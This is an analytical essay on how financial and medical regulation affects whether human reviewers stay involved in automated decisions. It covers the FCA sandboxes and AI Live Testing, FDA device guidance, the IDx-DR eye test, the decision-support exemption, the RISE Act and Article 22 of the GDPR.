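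Both studies have the same selection problem. The FCA chose firms that it judged innovative and ready to test, and those firms might have attracted investors anyway. Matching firms on industry and age can't account for the quality of their founders. Comparing earlier with later cohorts handles this better, because every firm in the comparison eventually entered the sandbox. Hellmann and colleagues found similar results when they reran their analysis on sandbox firms alone.

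Neither approach fully solves the problem of timing. Firms apply when their products are nearly ready to launch, which is also when they look for money. A before-and-after comparison may therefore credit the sandbox with funding that a firm would have raised anyway. A fairer test would compare firms the FCA narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The FCA turned down 96 applicants in the first two cohorts, so its files may contain enough cases.

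### What firms outside the sandbox gained

Hellmann and colleagues found clearer benefits for firms that never joined. When a start-up entered the sandbox, more high-growth companies appeared in its industry two quarters later and again at three quarters, and more firms outside the sandbox raised capital after four quarters. Booming industries might simply have supplied more applicants, so the researchers also examined the four quarters before each entry. All the significant links they report came after entry.

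That is suggestive rather than conclusive. They tested two outcomes in each of nine quarters, and at their loosest threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results in those 18 tests. They highlight three, one of which passes a much stricter test.

Imitation could explain the pattern. Hellmann and colleagues cite the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in Britain, which agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement. If the FCA let one lender run an AI agent without prior review, others could copy it in the same way.

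These spillovers also cast some doubt on the finding that participants gained nothing. If outsiders in the same industry benefit from the sandbox, comparing participants with those outsiders understates participants' gains.

### Did automated advice run without advisers?

Neither study recorded who approved a product's decisions. The closest measure is the number of employees, which rose after firms entered a sandbox, but not by a statistically significant amount. Headcount is also a poor measure of oversight, because new employees could be reviewers, programmers or salespeople.

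The advice tests are more informative. Several companies joined the sandbox to automate advice. Evalue tested a process for advising employees on retirement that Professional Adviser's *FCA names cohort approved sandbox firms* called "fully automated". Nationwide tested savings guidance and investment advice, and Standard Life's advice business, 1825, tested advice for people approaching retirement (Ellis, *1825 to develop automated advice for pre-retirees in FCA sandbox*).

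The FCA worried that software would recommend unsuitable products, so it made firms add safeguards before they began. "In most cases", the FCA wrote, qualified advisers checked the algorithms' advice. In one test, an experienced debt adviser sat in while the client used the software and could correct its recommendation before the client received it. The firm could use those corrections to improve the algorithm.

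Another firm automated the whole process, from the online questionnaire to the finished report. The client got the report at once, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. An adviser checked the report before the second message was sent. The firm could therefore test its software at full speed, but the automated share was zero, as in the other test, because the advice did not take effect until a person had approved it.

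Permission to test thus came with a human reviewer. At about the same time, some American robo-advisers were running accounts without a sandbox and without an employee checking each one. Special permission from a regulator was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for autonomy. The British sandbox may not have added the reviewers, though, because the same firms might have used human advisers anyway.

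The reviewers may still have made later automation easier, because every report they checked provided evidence about the software. By a standard rule of thumb, an adviser who checks n reports and finds no unsuitable advice can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. The table applies this rule to the error rates from the cost model.

| To show an error rate below | Reports an adviser must check without finding an error |
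|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 0.02% | 15,000 |

A small test can rule out frequent errors but not rare, expensive ones. The volume limits that protect customers during a test also leave the firm with less evidence to justify dropping its advisers afterwards. The FCA published its account while some advice tests were still running, and it did not say how many firms later stopped the adviser checks.

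### Why few firms joined Arizona's sandbox

Sandboxes had spread to 57 countries by 2021, but some attracted hardly anyone. Arizona passed the first American sandbox law for financial services in 2018. *First in the Nation* (Watkins, Daniels and Slayton, 2018) described the bargain as lower barriers to entry in exchange for limited access to the market. A company could serve up to 10,000 residents for two years without a state license. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Arizona Attorney General Launches Regulatory Sandbox* (2018), a company that succeeded needed an ordinary license to keep growing.

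Pew Charitable Trusts' *Relaxed Rules Attract Entrepreneurs to State Sandboxes* (2021) reported that only ten companies had taken part by June 2021. At that point, no company was enrolled in Arizona, Florida, Wyoming or Utah, the four states then taking applications. (Utah's fintech sandbox is separate from its later AI program.) In its first two cohorts alone, the FCA had accepted five times as many firms as Arizona.

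Part of the reason is market size. FCA authorization covers the whole UK, while Morgan Lewis' *Arizona to Fintech Companies Come Play in Our Sandbox* (2018) noted that Arizona's relief covered only business with the state's seven million residents. A start-up could also avoid licensing by selling its software to a bank, as BrightFi did after testing a banking app in Arizona's sandbox in 2019. Its chief technology officer valued the introductions to banks and regulators more than the lighter rules.

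Some states also had few rules for a sandbox to waive. When a Louisiana legislator proposed a sandbox and suggested that cryptocurrency companies might use it, a colleague held up his phone and said people could already buy cryptocurrency. The bill failed in committee.

Hawaii's sandbox, by contrast, drew 11 companies. The state's licensing rules had made it too expensive for cryptocurrency platforms to operate there. One of the 11, the bitcoin trading app River Financial, did business legally in 35 states, including all four with empty sandboxes, but joined only Hawaii's. This is one company, but it behaved as the cost model predicts, seeking special permission only where the default was restrictive.

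Arizona's sandbox provides no evidence about human oversight, because neither the companies nor the attorney general's office had published information about the tests. Outsiders could not tell whether customers had benefited, let alone who had reviewed the decisions.

### Do the FCA's AI schemes offer any relief?

The FCA (2026) reported that applications to its original sandbox and a related support service rose by 49% in a year. It has also added two schemes for AI, which differ greatly in what they offer.

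The Supercharged Sandbox, which the FCA launched with the chipmaker NVIDIA in 2025, mainly offers computing to firms that are still experimenting. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page lists powerful processors, AI development tools and synthetic data, which imitates real financial records. These may help a firm build a product faster. But a firm experimenting on synthetic data makes no decisions about real customers, so it doesn't yet face the question of whether a human must approve such decisions.

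AI Live Testing comes later, when a firm is ready to use its system on real customers. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) said the regulator could give firms "regulatory comfort", including individual guidance, waivers or modified rules. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, which governs the 2026 tests, says only that the FCA may consider these tools where appropriate. Neither list includes the no-enforcement letters available in the original sandbox. The FCA also expects participants to already hold any license they need, so restricted authorization, the original sandbox's main tool, has little role.

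Participants don't receive a seal of approval either. Towers and Mueller wrote in *AI Live Testing*, a paper for the FCA, that the scheme is not meant to approve or certify AI models, which they believe is outside its remit. A bank could leave with useful advice about its agent but no document that would protect it if a customer sued.

The FCA treats human involvement as part of the system under test and discusses it with each participant. In its proposal, it used the example of a lender's credit model and asked how much human oversight the model might need. Possible measures included rules for people to review and approve the model's decisions, a "stop button", and extra oversight during the test. As with automated advice, the early stages of permission may involve more human review than the firm eventually wants.

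Firms' comments on the proposal give some support to the claim about silence. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, only 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents complained of having no agreed framework for oversight, including the role of a human in the loop. Some said firms without clear direction "err on the side of caution". A few said senior managers held back because they did not know what would count as reasonable steps and feared personal penalties.

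Caution sometimes meant not launching AI at all, even with a reviewer. Many respondents described projects that worked in trials but never launched, partly because of regulatory uncertainty and partly because of skills shortages. In those cases, the old process continues under regulatory silence, and any people in it keep their jobs without reviewing AI. Clear permission might then lead a firm to launch AI under human review, which would change employees' work without raising the automated share.

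A few firms asked for a safe harbor that would give some regulatory comfort to firms that shared their test results, including failures. The FCA said it would consider respondents' suggestions. Under the current terms, the FCA decides whether to grant any relief and can end a firm's participation at any time.

The scheme is small. Seven firms joined the first cohort, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and eight joined the second, including Barclays and UBS. The second cohort began testing in April 2026, and its projects include payments by AI agents. The FCA expects testing to end this year and plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

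In its proposal, the FCA suggested measuring success by the number of firms that applied and tested, the types of model they used, what the models were used for, their effect on the market and the outcomes for customers. It did not suggest counting decisions that took effect without human approval. With so few participants, the FCA could ask each firm what share of its decisions these made up, at the start of testing and again a year after the firm left. The answers would show whether the human reviewers were temporary.

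## Did clearer FDA guidance bring medical devices to market sooner?

The FDA approved high-risk medical devices about six months faster after it published its criteria, according to the most careful estimate based on application and approval dates. However, only 15 of the devices in that study were submitted after the criteria came out. The devices studied were mainly stents and heart valves. Unlike these, an AI eye test that the FDA authorized in 2018 replaces a specialist's judgment, and clinics have been slow to use it.

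### What each risk class requires

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. A company making a Class I device, such as a tongue depressor, generally only has to register its facility. A Class II device usually needs a 510(k), a submission arguing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A Class III device, such as a pacemaker, needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost of dealing with the FDA at $24 million for a 510(k) and $75 million for premarket approval.

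A device with no equivalent on the market starts in Class III. Since 1997, its maker has been able to request a "De Novo" classification, which places the device in Class I or II if known precautions are enough to make it safe. Makers of similar devices can later file a 510(k) comparing theirs with the first. Few devices go through premarket approval. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* (Svempe, 2024) reports an average of 38 premarket approvals a year from 2015 to 2020, compared with 2,982 clearances through the 510(k) process.

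### Why the first device of a kind waits longer

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, studied 847 high-risk devices whose makers applied for approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA groups devices by design and function into product codes. Drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine, have their own code. Stern compared the first device in each code with the first competitor to apply after its approval. The first device spent 34% longer under review, a difference of 7.2 months, after adjusting for the year, the company, the medical specialty and any expedited review.

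Almost all of the extra delay fell on the first device. When Stern dropped first devices from the sample, order of entry no longer predicted approval time. Drugs showed the opposite pattern, as approval took about 2% longer with each successive entrant.

Stern estimated that tying up capital for 7.2 months costs a company at least $6.7 million. Among heart devices, small private companies made up 7 to 17% of pioneers and 14 to 23% of followers, depending on how Stern defined them. The gap is borderline statistically significant, but it fits the idea that delay deters companies with little money.

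Reviewers might be slow with a pioneer because the technology is new to them, or because nobody has settled what evidence the company should submit. Stern could separate these explanations because the FDA sometimes gives a redesigned version of a familiar device its own product code. It did this for some implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, more than a decade after approving the first one. Stern sorted about 180 heart devices into eight families, such as defibrillators and pacemakers. Being first in a product code added 5.3 months even when the FDA already knew the family, while being first in a family added no detectable delay.

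Stern's conclusion that technological novelty explains little of the delay is stronger than the data support. With only eight families, the margin of error for the effect of being first in a family runs from about 12 months faster to 10 months slower, so new technology could still matter a good deal.

### What changed when the FDA published its criteria

The companies in Stern's study all knew they needed approval, but the FDA hadn't said what evidence it would accept, and guessing wrong could be costly. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, believed it was close to approval in 2002. The FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

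Between 2008 and 2010 the agency published guidance on how it would evaluate four kinds of heart device. Stern compared approval times before and after:

| Device | Guidance published | Applications studied | Average months to approval before | Average months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 9 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 7 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
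| Heart valves | January 2010 | 6 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Other stents | April 2010 | 42 | 13.5 | 8.0 |

Approval times fell for all four. To allow for other changes, Stern matched each application with two similar ones for heart devices that never received guidance, and estimated a reduction of 6.1 months, or 41%. The estimated reduction was 10.1 months in a before-and-after comparison with statistical controls, but the margin of error was wide, from less than one month to about 19 months. The journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), also concludes that objective guidelines meaningfully reduced approval times.

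Missing applications may exaggerate the effect. Stern ended the main sample with applications from 2007 because a later cutoff would have captured only the fastest recent approvals. All the applications that followed guidance came after 2007, so slow ones still under review may be missing. The FDA also chose which devices to write guidance for, and it may have picked those its reviewers already understood well. The FDA reports that its device reviews slowed from 2002 to 2010 and sped up afterwards, but this is a smaller concern because matching applications by year should remove much of that trend.

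Stern measures review time from the date a company applies, so a shorter review doesn't necessarily mean an earlier launch. If guidance reveals that the FDA wants another trial, the company can run it before applying, which shortens the review but doesn't bring the launch forward. On the other hand, guidance might keep a company from running the wrong trial, and Stern's figures wouldn't include that benefit.

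Faster reviews may also let through more faulty devices. In *Longer Review Times Associated With Fewer Adverse Events for High-Risk Heart Devices*, Mezher (2017) reported on an analysis of devices approved from 2000 to 2010. Those with longer reviews had fewer reports of harm in their first four years on the market. This is only a correlation, and delays caused by confusion over which forms to file don't protect patients.

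Stern recommends publishing guidance sooner and arranging earlier meetings between companies and the FDA, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. But regulators learn what to ask for partly from the first few applicants, which limits how early guidance can come, so pioneers will often have to manage without it. The FDA had already approved four drug-eluting stents by the time it published its criteria for them.

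### What happened when the FDA asked for less

The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower class. Daily-wear soft contact lenses went from Class III to Class II, and ventilator tubing went from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared the types that the FDA moved with several groups of types that it had not yet moved or never moved. Some had similar earlier records, some treated similar conditions, and some were moved only later. The groups had followed similar trends before the moves, which makes it more likely that the moves caused the later differences.

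| Change relative to comparison groups | Class III to II (12 device types) | Class II to I (56 device types) |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up 140% or more | Up 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| Companies new to the field | Up 600% (from FDA submissions) | Up 72% (from patents) |
| Prices of related medical procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Reports of serious harm | No consistent change | Hospitalizations down 61–71% |

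The 600% increase started from a low base. Before the change, a typical device type attracted one new company every ten years, so the increase brings that to about seven. The effect is still large, and companies with the least experience of FDA approval gained the most.

These companies already knew what the old class required, and the FDA then required less. Rogers's study is therefore evidence that loosening a restrictive default brings in more products, which supports part of the claim about permission. The study doesn't test what happens when a regulator clarifies its rules without loosening them.

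Rogers attributes the surprising fall in hospitalizations to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave the makers of many Class II devices substantial protection against injury claims, and they lost that protection when the devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large companies, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. The devices moved in 2015 had no such protection to lose, and their safety didn't change. In the cost model, dropping an approval requirement may therefore raise what a company expects to pay for its errors, whereas a safe harbor lowers it. An AI company that no longer needed FDA clearance, but could no longer cite it in court, might have more reason to keep a human reviewer.

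Rogers's results apply to established, lower-risk devices, since those are the ones the FDA chooses to move to a lower class. Rogers also estimated that moving a device type from Class II to Class I tends to reduce the share of serious harm reports only when the type is at least about 63 years old. For moves from Class III to Class II, the threshold is about 30 years. These estimates are rough, but diagnostic AI is decades short of both thresholds.

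Some estimates also changed a lot between drafts. An earlier version of *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) found that patent quality improved tenfold after devices moved to Class I, while the 2025 version found that citations per patent rose by 87%. A Cato Institute summary of a still earlier draft reported that procedure prices fell by 40% after devices moved from Class III to Class II, but the 2025 version, which uses different insurance data, found no such fall. The increases in patents and new companies appear in every version, so they deserve more confidence.

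### From a withdrawn software policy to the 2013 app guidance

The FDA's silence created even more uncertainty for software, where companies often couldn't tell whether they needed approval at all. In 1989 the agency drafted a policy on which computer products it would treat as medical devices. Medical software then spread and became more varied, and the agency withdrew the draft in 2005, later explaining that a single policy for all of it had become impractical. According to BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*, the withdrawal left the industry "somewhat in the dark" about when software counted as a device.

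The FDA was only partly silent, because it still classified particular kinds of software one at a time. But a company with a new kind of software had no general rule to consult until July 2011, when the agency published draft guidance on mobile apps.

The FDA issued the final version in September 2013. Cooley's *FDA Issues Final Guidance Regarding Mobile Medical Applications* explains that the agency would regulate only apps that met the legal definition of a device and could endanger patients if they failed. The FDA promised enforcement discretion for a long list of lower-risk apps, according to Citeline's *FDA Emphasizes “Deregulatory” Efforts In Mobile Medical Apps Final Guidance*. Some digital health companies and groups praised the guidance, while others wished the FDA had waited. FDA's *Mobile Medical Applications* (2015) updated the guidance to match new guidance on systems that store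 and transmit medical data.

The 2013 guidance saved cautious developers of apps on that list months of work on a 510(k) that the agency didn't want. It probably led to few clinicians being replaced, because apps that can do little harm seldom do a doctor's job. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Mobile Medical Apps* (2013) pointed out that the guidance didn't address a harder case, software that advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment. Congress later exempted some of that software.

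### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, usually without early symptoms, so people with diabetes need a yearly eye exam. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether it finds this damage. No physician reviews the images at the clinic. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. In a trial of 900 patients, the software detected the damage in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

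If 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the software would, at those rates, refer 174 of them to a specialist and miss the other 26. It would also refer 74 healthy people. No doctor looks at the images of the 26, so their best chance of a diagnosis is next year's test. In return, about 750 people get a result without seeing a specialist. Results were similar at a group of clinics described by KFF Health News, where the AI found disease in nearly a quarter of about 700 patients.

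The default was restrictive, because the maker couldn't legally sell the software as a diagnostic device without the FDA's authorization. So the agency's permission did make autonomy possible here. The FDA granted it through the De Novo route, which created a category that followers could join by filing a 510(k). A rival, EyeArt, obtained clearance in 2020, so IDx-DR had the market to itself for roughly two years. The pioneers in Stern's sample, which were riskier devices, had an average of 3.8 years.

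Later entrants gained an established category but still had to produce evidence. The maker of another rival, AEYE-DS, tested it in three clinical studies with more than 1,200 patients in all, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy compared to reading center multi-expert clinical review*. Together, these studies were larger than the pioneer's.

The maker of IDx-DR also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. In the cost model, this moves much of the expected cost of errors from the clinic to the manufacturer. A clinic that would have paid a specialist to check the results for fear of a lawsuit therefore has less reason to.

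### Cleared, but not widely used

FDA clearance lets a company sell a device but doesn't show whether anyone uses it. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* reported that little was known about adoption, even though the FDA had approved more than 500 medical AI devices. It measured use by counting insurance claims with billing codes created for AI.

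The billing code for autonomous eye tests, 92229, took effect in January 2021, almost three years after the FDA authorized IDx-DR. That wait was more than five times as long as the six months that FDA guidance saved in Stern's study. Clinics could buy the test in the meantime but had no dedicated code for billing insurers.

A code didn't bring rapid adoption either. *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes* (Sylvia, 2024) describes a study of 62 American healthcare organizations with records on more than 107 million patients. Fewer than 5% of the patients with diabetes had received imaging for diabetic retinopathy, and use of AI was minimal, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*. The 5% figure probably leaves out many examinations done without a camera or at outside opticians.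 The finding on AI is more reliable, because a clinic that used AI would normally have recorded the code.

AI use grew faster in Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, but from a tiny base. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* found that the number of members receiving care billed under an AI code rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, the latest year in its data. That was still under 0.2% of everyone on Medicare. Nearly 100,000 members received AI services for coronary artery disease over the six years, far more than for any other condition. In those services, software estimates blood flow from a heart scan and a physician interprets the result. The most common medical AI in these figures was therefore decision support, which doesn't raise the automated share.

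Payment explains part of this pattern. The coronary codes arrived in 2018, more than two years before the next group, so they had more time to build up use. For many other products, billing didn't guarantee payment. AuntMinnie reported that Medicare paid about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims from 2018 to 2023.

However, the autonomous eye test was the only AI service on Manatt's list with a standard national payment, $45.75, and it still didn't lead. That fee may not cover a clinic's costs. If the camera, software and staff time cost $1,000 a month (an invented figure), a clinic would need to do 22 tests a month to break even. The group described by KFF Health News did about 58 a month across all its clinics, so a small practice could easily fall short.

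Another practical obstacle is connecting AI to a clinic's existing systems. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* reports that clinics using Epic, a widely used medical records system, can now order the AEYE-DS test from a patient's chart. A nurse or medical assistant takes one picture of each eye, and the result goes into the record automatically. This could speed up adoption without any change in FDA policy, but claims data from 2023 are too old to show any such effect.

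### How many specialists does the software replace?

Even where clinics do use the eye test, many of the patients tested would not otherwise have seen a specialist that year. Risa Wolf told a workshop on diabetic eye disease that autonomous AI had raised screening rates among young patients from 49% to 95%, according to *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*.

Suppose a clinic with 1,000 patients achieves the same increase, a fifth of its patients have the disease, and the software performs as IDx-DR did in its trial. Suppose also that specialists make no mistakes and every referred patient attends the appointment.

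| | Specialist examinations only | AI test first |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 490 | 950 |
| Patients a specialist examines | 490 | 236 |
| Cases found | 98 | 166 |

The software would handle about 75% of the tests without a specialist, and specialists would do roughly half as many first examinations as before. But 460 of the 950 tests would go to people who previously weren't tested, so the software wouldn't replace a specialist's examination in those cases. The clinic would also find 68 more people with the disease, many of whom would need a specialist to monitor or treat them for years.

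## Can a safe harbor keep the human in place?

A safe harbor speeds up the removal of human reviewers only if companies can qualify for it without them. Lawmakers can instead make human involvement a condition of protection. US law has done this for some medical software since 2016, and a bill in Congress would do the same for AI developers' liability. The European Union's limits on automated decisions have a similar effect because they don't apply when a person is really involved. Industry lawyers openly describe the incentive to keep a person involved, but hardly anyone has checked how much it has changed products.

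### The exemption for decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exemption, lists four criteria. Software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
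2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, lab results or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

The third and fourth criteria require a human. A company can skip FDA review if its software advises doctors and shows its reasoning, but not if the software acts on that advice itself. In 1987, an FDA draft policy had already exempted software that left room for "competent human intervention", according to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*.

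Under the first criterion, a human reviewer does not change whether some products count as devices. The eye test IDx-DR analyzes photographs of the retina, so it would be a device even if an ophthalmologist checked every result. The exemption therefore gives companies no reason to keep a human reviewer if their software analyzes scans or heart rhythms.

### How the condition changed from 2017 to 2026

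*Genetic database software as medical devices* reports that under the FDA's first draft guidance, from December 2017, software for clinicians would be exempt only if the clinician could reach the same recommendation alone, without relying primarily on the software. Congress had not exempted software for patients, but the FDA proposed enforcement discretion for it on much the same terms, with the patient reviewing the recommendation.

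In the 2019 draft, the FDA took risk into account by planning not to enforce the device rules on software that informed a doctor's decisions about non-serious conditions, even if the doctor could not check the reasoning. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) gives the example of software that suggests what a patient may be allergic to. Review by a clinician mattered mainly for serious conditions. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019) explains that software for patients to use without a clinician could also escape enforcement if the condition was not serious and the patient could evaluate the basis for the advice.

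The final version of September 2022 left out these concessions and interpreted the third criterion more strictly. To meet it, software had to offer options instead of one specific answer, and it could not support urgent decisions. Even a score for a patient's risk of a disease counted as a specific answer. The FDA stated without qualification that software advising patients was a device.

The agency's reason was automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. In the 2022 text, which Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reprints, the FDA argued that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer when the software gives only one than when it gives a list. To qualify for an exemption, software now had to give clinicians a choice as well as let them check its reasoning.

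On January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed that requirement. It still holds that software giving one specific answer fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, or that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble, can now qualify. Software that makes a prediction for the next 24 hours cannot, because the doctor probably wouldn't have time to check it.

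The FDA also changed its position on some cancer software. In 2022 it listed as a device a tool that used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy to pick a specific chemotherapy drug. In 2026 it listed as exempt a similar tool that tells the doctor the patient belongs to the group for which a drug is approved.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, and that its commissioner presented them as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Yet the FDA kept a role for the clinician in several of its new examples, which specify that a professional should review, revise and finalize the software's output. A company that relies on the new policy has weaker protection than one that meets all four criteria, because the FDA can withdraw the policy on its own.

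### A tool that recommends a dose

Suppose a company's software suggests a daily dose of thyroid hormone based on a patient's age, weight and latest blood test. The FDA's examples don't include a dosing tool for clinicians, so the table below applies the agency's general criteria. A single lab result counts as medical information, and the doctor has time to think.

| Version of the product | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
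|---|---|---|
| Doctor sees several possible doses, with reasons | Exempt | Exempt |
| Doctor sees one dose, with reasons, and no other is appropriate | Device | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Doctor sees one dose, with reasons, though others are appropriate | Device | Device |
| Doctor sees a dose without the reasons | Device | Device |
| Software changes the dose itself | Device | Device |

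The FDA's closest example to the last row is a calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take, which is a device under both versions. Enforcement discretion doesn't help an autonomous product, since no professional uses its recommendation to make a decision. Having a doctor check the doses a week later probably wouldn't help either, because only prior review counts toward the exemption.

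The 2026 change depends on whether only one dose is appropriate, and the FDA gives examples but no general test for this. Doctors often disagree. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), an evaluation of an AI agent that sorts home-monitored patients by urgency, clinicians were unanimous in only 42.8% of cases. If dosing leads to similar disagreement, a company that wants to show a single dose may often have trouble arguing that no other dose is appropriate.

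The cost of FDA review gives the company a strong reason to keep the doctor. Suppose the autonomous version needed a 510(k), at the $24 million average that Rogers cited. In the cost model, dropping the $4 review saves $2 per dose, because extra errors cost the other $2. Even if customers paid the company that whole saving, it would have to sell decisions for 12 million doses to recover the cost of the 510(k). If better software cut the cost of extra errors to 20 cents per dose, the company would need about 6.3 million. The exemption therefore gives small companies a stronger reason than large ones to keep the doctor, and that reason weakens as the software improves.

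The developer avoids the costs of FDA regulation. It also doesn't pay for the doctor, because a hospital that buys decision support supplies and pays for its own reviewers.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025 US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. According to its findings, a "lack of clarity regarding liability" is holding back AI in professional services, which is close to the claim about regulatory silence. But the bill would reward developers for selling to professionals rather than replacing them.

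A developer would be immune from civil lawsuits over its AI's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product while serving a client. To qualify, the developer would have to:

- publish a model card, which describes the system's training data, testing and limitations, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape its behavior
- redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and justify each redaction in writing
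- give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, ways the product fails and suitable uses
- update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure.

A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity only for harm that the missing update caused. The immunity would not cover fraud or reckless or willful misconduct.

Professionals would get no such protection. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) states that they would keep their legal duty to verify what the AI produces.

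Suppose an AI makes a harmful error in 0.3% of cases, a professional catches two-thirds of those errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. With the professional, uncaught errors cost $1 per case, and the developer pays none of it. If the developer sold the same AI directly to the public, it could be liable for the full $3 per case. That is more than the $2 of extra errors counted in the cost model, so the bill would discourage developers from dropping the professional more than the error-catching alone would justify.

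The RISE Act does not require the professional to approve each output before it takes effect. An accountant who let an AI agent file routine tax returns and checked a sample later might still be "using" the agent. If so, the bill would preserve the accountant's role without ensuring that anyone reviews the returns before they are filed.

The RISE Act is not law. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* showed the bill still with the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026, months after it was supposed to take effect. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

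### Automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about individuals that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's highest court reads this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the individual never objects. The exceptions include consent and decisions necessary for a contract, according to National Law Review. A company that can't use an exception can still avoid Article 22's restrictions by having a person take part in the decision.

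How much that person has to do is less clear. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* noted that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers. If an employee's glance at the screen were enough, companies could easily escape the restriction.

The Court of Justice of the EU first ruled on Article 22's scope in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan because of a credit score from the agency SCHUFA, according to TLT's *SCHUFA case*. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court disagreed, holding that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German judges' statement that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Michalsons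 reports that the case then went back to Germany, where judges had to decide whether national law provided an exception.

The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as one made by another company's staff. Suppose 1,000 people with poor scores apply to a bank and its employees refuse 990 of them. The score would probably count as the decision, even though an employee signed every refusal. If the employees refused 600 after looking at other evidence, the score probably wouldn't count as the decision. The court set no threshold between these cases.

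Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Decisions with "meaningful human involvement" still fall outside these rules.

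This moves British lenders towards a permissive default. A lender that reviewed 1,000 decisions in advance at $4 each would spend $4,000, but it would spend only $500 if it reviewed just the 20 that customers contested, at $25 each. People would still check the contested decisions, but only after those decisions took effect, so the share of decisions made automatically could reach 100%.

Researchers could compare lenders that use the same software in Britain and the EU. If Article 22 was keeping people involved in loan decisions, the share made without them should now rise faster in Britain. The difference may be small, though, since many EU lenders could already rely on consent or the exception for contracts.

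### Would a reviewer in name only be enough?

A company could meet all these conditions with a person who approves everything. The Cures Act is the most vulnerable to this, because its fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies the same weakness in European device law, where legal categories depend on intended purpose, while AI's influence on clinicians depends on how clinicians behave. The software could remain exempt even if doctors accepted 99.9% of the thyroid doses without opening the explanation.

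A clinician's presence can also deflect attention from the developer. Australia has a similar exemption, and *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* argues that the clinician's independent role there helps protect software companies from regulators.

The FDA's conditions can help a careful doctor catch a mistake. They exclude urgent decisions, where nobody would have time to check the software's output. The FDA also recommends that developers describe the data behind their software, report how well it performed in validation studies and flag missing patient information, but it can't make a busy doctor read any of this.

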